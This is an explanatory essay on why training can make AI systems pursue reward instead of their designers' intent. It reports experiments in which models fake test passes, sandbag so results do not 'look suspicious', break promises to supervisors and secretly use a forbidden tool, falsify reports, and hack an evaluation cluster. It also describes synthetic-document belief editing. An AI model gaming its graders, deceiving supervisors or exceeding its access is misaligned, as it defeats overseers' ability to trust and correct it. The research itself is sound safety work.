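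*Reward Function Design*, an essay on how to choose rewards for future AI, notes that a penalty for lying looks the same to an AI as a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose every lie saves a system effort worth 0.1, and its supervisor catches every obvious lie but no subtle ones. A system that never lies gains nothing, while one that tells only subtle lies gains 0.1 each time. Training will favour the second system even though the supervisor punishes every lie it catches, and even if both systems understand that the supervisor wants no lies at all.

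The essay argues that any reward based only on outward behaviour has this weakness, and that a sufficiently capable AI trained in this way will eventually scheme. It suggests that human social instincts work differently, because people can feel proud or ashamed just by imagining what their friends would think, even if the friends will never find out. Designers might imitate this with rewards that depend partly on what is happening inside the AI. This is speculative, since it relies on a theory about the brain and on reading an AI's thoughts accurately enough to reward the right ones.

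### People and evolution

People can know what natural selection selected them for and still want other things. Selection favoured ancestors who left more surviving descendants, partly by giving them desires that usually led to children, such as the desire for sex. Contraception lets people satisfy that desire without having children, and many people use it, including evolutionary biologists, who know what selection favoured.

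If we treat the number of descendants as Y and sexual pleasure as X, a biologist who uses contraception recognises the gap in the first two of the three senses, because they have a concept of Y and evidence that it differs from X. But they don't treat the difference as a reason to have more children, and learning about evolution doesn't usually lead people to do so. If people cared about spreading their genes for its own sake, donating sperm or eggs would be far more popular than it is.

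The comparison is limited because evolution has no wishes for the biologist to ignore. The example shows that an agent can understand the process that shaped it without adopting that process's standard of success, but it doesn't show that an agent would disregard its designers' wishes.

Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could hardly have made them want it directly. But a language model may have a good idea of what its users want long before it finishes training. Suppose our ancestors had seen a small light whenever they did something that would increase the number of their descendants. They might have come to want more descendants, or just to want to see the light. Wanting to see the light would also have led them to have more descendants, until someone found a way to make the light appear without having children.

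Contraception is good evidence that an intelligent mind can know what goal was intended without wanting to pursue it. It is weak evidence of how often this will happen in AI, because engineers can use training examples and concepts that evolution never had.

### Whether trained agents want reward

The genie argument assumes that the agent already has the wrong goal. Alex Turner doubts that training an agent with reward will usually make reward its goal. The training program uses the reward to adjust the agent after it acts, so the agent may never perceive the reward or have any concept of it. Similarly, a bottle cap's shape suits its purpose very well, but the cap doesn't pursue any purpose.

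Turner imagines people who watch an AI through a webcam and press a reward button whenever it makes them smile. Many researchers would expect a sufficiently intelligent version to seize the button, or to paralyse people's faces into smiles. Turner thinks either outcome is possible, but he thinks both predictions assume too much about what training would produce. The AI might instead acquire many separate habits triggered by different situations, such as telling a joke when someone is nearby. Turner still expects something to go wrong, but doesn't claim to know what.

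The way some people avoid addictive drugs supports part of this view. *Reward Function Design* points out that a highly addictive drug would produce a strong reward in the brain, and that many people refuse to try it for that reason. Some people who are already addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. They know how to get the reward and take steps to make it unavailable. This is sensible from their point of view, but a programmer who had written the reward function would have less reason to be pleased, because the agent would be editing the function to suit some other goal.

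Turner's critics reply that training favours compact solutions. A general ability to solve problems, combined with one simple goal, might need fewer of a network's parameters than a long list of habits. Turner answers that working out every decision from a single goal would waste a lot of computation, and that people, the only general intelligence available to study, don't do it. No experiment settled the disagreement. Both sides accept that training could produce an agent that wants something other than Y, and an agent made of habits can fail its designers without wanting reward.

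### How a goal could shift

Training may be unable to determine whether an agent values X or Y if the two have always gone together. Suppose the cleaning robot gives every plan a score,

score = *a* × X + *b* × Y

and training adjusts *a* and *b* until the scores match the rewards. As long as the sensor is accurate, X equals Y, so any weights that add up to 1 match the rewards perfectly. A robot with all its weight on the floor and a robot with all its weight on the sensor would behave identically.

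The weights might still change, because a robot that learns by noticing patterns would eventually notice that X and Y always agree. Depending on its design, some of the value it had attached to one might then spread to the other, much as a person may come to love money after years of wanting it only for what it buys. This could happen even after training had ended, when rewards no longer corrected the robot.

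If the sensor sometimes fails during training, the pressure on the weights is stronger. Suppose the robot starts with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so it cares only about the floor. Then a glitch makes the sensor read 1 over a filthy floor. The robot expects a reward of 0 and gets 1. A common learning rule changes each weight by a fraction of the error, here a tenth, times the quantity that the weight applies to. Since X is 1 and Y is 0, *a* rises to 0.1 and *b* stays at 1.

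The weights now add up to 1.1, so in later ordinary rounds the robot expects slightly too much. The rule lowers both weights equally until they add up to 1 again, which leaves 0.05 on X and 0.95 on Y. Each later glitch cuts the weight on Y by another 5%. After 14 glitches, the robot gives more weight to the sensor than to the floor. After 32, covering the sensor scores about 0.81 and sweeping scores 0.8, so the robot covers the sensor with a cloth.

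The robot could see the dirt the whole time. Its goal could change without it being wrong about the floor or about what its owner wanted.

If the owner had noticed each glitch and corrected the reward to match the floor, the same rule would have pushed the weights towards Y, even in a robot that started out caring only about the sensor. But a more sophisticated robot could also acquire a third concept, the reward recorded after any corrections. That concept would match its rewards perfectly even when she missed a glitch, so training would favour it over both X and Y.

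*Reward Function Design* describes the resulting dilemma. If designers train an agent's desires to fit the reward very closely, the desires will also fit the reward's errors. If they stop training early, the agent keeps whatever desires it had at that point, which may also be wrong.

### Scoring high and trying to score high

To find out what actual language models do, experimenters have to separate a model that gets a high score from one that is trying to get one. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Meinke, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting accordingly. Meinke gives an example of each combination:

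| | Does not reason about reward | Reasons about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as intended | Solves a coding task as asked | Considers faking a pass on the tests, expects a grader to notice, and solves the task properly |
| Behaves in an unintended way | A game-playing boat goes round in circles collecting points | Fakes a pass on the tests because it expects a higher score |

The boat recognises nothing, since it has no concept of a reward or of what its designers wanted. Many experiments on reward hacking can't show whether a language model is any different. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, describes language models trained on four games with hidden loopholes. The loopholes involved proxy measures, tampering with rewards, models that graded themselves, and rules that applied only in certain contexts. The models often learned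 to exploit them without being told to. This shows that training can reward the use of loopholes, but it doesn't test any of the three senses of recognition, because a model could learn a trick that raises its reward without any idea that it was a trick.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, says in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program or playing down problems with their work. It adds that this behaviour is still somewhat incoherent, so the systems are not single-mindedly pursuing high scores.

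*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, contains the main collection of such cases. In one, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tried with the same setup. A model that tries to get information about the tests in this way must in some way distinguish passing them from doing the task. The behaviour alone doesn't establish whether it also considered what its users would think.

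Højmark and colleagues cite a clearer case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It had apparently worked out that somebody would object, and hid what it had done for that reason. The crook with the counterfeit notes knows they are fake in the same way. However, this single episode doesn't show how often the model behaves like this.

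Meinke thinks a more serious incident also involved reward-seeking. AI models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took over an internal computer cluster used for evaluations. Meinke argues that nobody could have rewarded these particular actions in training, so the models must have derived them from a more general pursuit of high reward. This is reasonable, but a general habit of getting around obstacles could produce similar behaviour. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know how the models would have acted if they had thought something else earned the reward.

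### What models leave unsaid

One could look for the answer in models' written reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a model that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data next to the request showed that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model represented both the request and the grader's preference, reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

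A model's written reasoning can't be the only test, because the model may leave things out. On a set of tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of OpenAI's o3 mentioned graders in 30 to 32% of their transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. Some of those actions must have occurred in transcripts that never mention a grader, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that a model hasn't thought about one.

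Researchers at Anthropic examined what was happening inside their models instead. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled, even where neither the instructions nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers could tell from the model's internal activity whether an environment was easy to exploit. When they suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell. The monitoring result is evidence of a concept of the grader, and the suppression result shows that the concept affected what the model did. Neither establishes whether the model thought that the grader rewarded something different from what users wanted.

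### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues created that disagreement on purpose. They changed what a model believed its grader rewards to test whether its behaviour depended on that belief.

Researchers couldn't just tell the model what the grader wanted, because it might suspect a test. In one example, a model decided to follow the users because it thought graders would reward this, so serving the users was apparently a means to satisfy the graders. In another, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred, so its choice was weak evidence of what it would do if it thought the conflict was real.

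The experimenters therefore used invented documents to change the models' beliefs. Another AI system wrote thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks, describing a world in which the grader preferred one thing and some other authority preferred the opposite. There were about 4,600 documents for each side of a disagreement. The experimenters trained the models on them the way language models first learn from ordinary text. The documents described what each authority wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, so the models couldn't copy the behaviour.

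The other authority was the model's users, OpenAI's leadership, or a fictional European law called the Digital Code Clarity Act. The disagreements were mostly over trivial points of programming style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. The model was unlikely to have strong preferences of its own about these, so any consistent choice was probably an attempt to please someone.

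For each disagreement, the experimenters trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader wanted a feature *f* and the other authority wanted its opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy's work contained *f*, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants *f*) − R(other authority wants *f*)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader.

An earlier version of the experiment failed because it changed only one authority's preferences at a time. A model that wanted to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style, and adopted it because it reasoned that the leadership must support the law. Similarly, a model that cared only about its users might follow the grader because it assumed that the grader knew what users wanted. Giving the grader and the users opposing preferences rules out this explanation.

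The models came from four stages of a training run in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o3 more capable, and none had received safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies at each stage, one for each combination of 3 features, 6 pairs of authorities and 2 directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, models from later stages sided with the grader more strongly, whichever authority opposed it. Their behavior changed much less between stages when the disagreement didn't involve the grader. The trend was clearest on short programming problems and weaker or mixed on some longer ones.

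### The broken promise

Højmark and colleagues also tested a disagreement with higher stakes. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
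|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader wanted completion multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68 in the late version, but only doubled them in the early version. A second test, in which the model had to falsify reports to regulators to avoid bad consequences, showed the same pattern.

This experiment tests the third sense of recognition most directly. The experimenters supply the concepts and the evidence through the documents, then measure whether the model treats the difference between what the grader favors and what its developers want as a reason to act. The late version usually did, and it chose what the grader favors.

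In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership regarded any broken promise as a serious failure. It then considered how graders would usually mark its work, made the promise, and wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." Afterward it used the tool without telling anyone. This behavior is very close to what the genie argument describes, though the experimenters picked the transcript because it was striking.

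Other transcripts fit the argument less well. In one, the model remembered that the grader preferred single quotation marks but not that the leadership preferred double ones. A model that has forgotten its developers' wishes isn't disregarding them. Højmark and colleagues found that models often failed to recall the documents in some kinds of task, so we can't tell from the gap how many of the choices involved knowing both preferences and rejecting one.

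The 9% figure is also less reassuring than it looks. The late version kept its promise in the other 91% of cases even though its developers' leadership wanted the task finished, but the grader in that condition wanted honesty. Its honesty therefore seems to have depended on what it thought the grader would reward. When it believed the grader wanted the task finished, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. It may have assumed all along that finishing the task was what counted.

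None of this shows that reward was the model's final goal. A model might please its grader for another reason, such as to keep its other goals from being changed. Højmark and colleagues count both kinds of model as reward-seeking because they behave alike while a grader is watching. The two kinds could behave very differently if the grader lost its power over them.

### Checks and a failed replication

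To test their measure, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to please graders, another to please users, and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the measure identified the right authority every time. It did less well with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The experimenters think this version learned poorly to favour users, since the original model already favoured graders. That is plausible, but it also means the measure is more reliable for comparing versions of a model than for identifying exactly which authority a model tries to please.

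They then tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. For one feature of programming style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The cheating had not involved programming style, so this training seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

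An attempt to repeat the main finding on a different model failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, an openly documented language model, from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no sign of the increase seen in o3. This was one person's course project, and the result has several possible explanations. Olmo's training may have been too different from o3's to produce the effect, or the invented documents may have worked less well on Olmo. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every model trained with reinforcement learning becomes a reward-seeker.

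### Giving permission to cheat

Designers may be able to influence what a model learns from cheating by changing what they ask for. Højmark and colleagues cite several studies, including a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models trained to exploit their rewards also behaved worse in unrelated situations. They suggest that such a model learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly.

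The remedy in these studies, which researchers call inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is allowed. Suppose a model is asked for a working program and passes its tests by writing in the expected answers. Each time it is rewarded for this, it learns to put the score ahead of the request. But if it was told that any way of passing the tests is acceptable, it is doing what the designers asked. The intended goal and the proxy no longer differ, so the model needn't learn to choose between them. Similarly, Betley and colleagues found that the model did not become hostile when they gave a legitimate reason for requesting insecure code.

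This bears on the third sense of recognition. The model performs the same trick in both cases, but in only one does it have to knowingly go against the designers' wishes. If the instructions change what it learns, its understanding of those wishes must be affecting its training. A model with permission to cheat still gets practice at cheating. Højmark and colleagues describe the remedy as only partly effective and cite later work in which models still learned undesirable behaviour.

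### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If o3 began to reason more about its grader during training, the variety of its tasks may be part of the reason. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in almost any environment, while a trick specific to one environment earns reward only there.

Suppose a training run has 24 sessions, and each session doubles the strength of every strategy that helps in it. A local trick starts out a million times stronger than the habit of thinking about the grader. If all 24 sessions use the same environment, both strategies double 24 times and the trick stays a million times stronger. If the sessions are spread evenly over 12 environments, each with its own trick, every trick doubles only twice, while the habit of thinking about the grader still doubles 24 times. The habit therefore grows 2²², or about 4 million, times more than each trick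 and ends up about four times as strong as any of them.

*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a mathematical toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very unlikely at the start, training with enough variety can make it dominate, and the variety required follows a simple scaling law. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. It aims to help developers find and address the pressures that spread misaligned traits. Neither work covers whether a model recognises the gap between the proxy and the intended goal.

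Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that leads to good scores without much extra reasoning, and that the same is true of a family of related goals. For example, a model might care about its score on the current task, or about whether its developers will keep using it. These goals would lead to the same behaviour in most of training but could lead to different behaviour later.

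Wanting to do what people mean is also useful in almost every environment, so varied training would favor it over local tricks about as much as it favors reward-seeking. It would lose to reward-seeking only where the grader rewarded something people didn't want, or where predicting the grader was easier than understanding the request. In the toy example, if the grader made no mistakes, both general strategies would double 24 times, and whichever started stronger would stay ahead. If the grader mistakenly rewarded cheating in three of the sessions, reward-seeking would gain a factor of eight over the other strategy.
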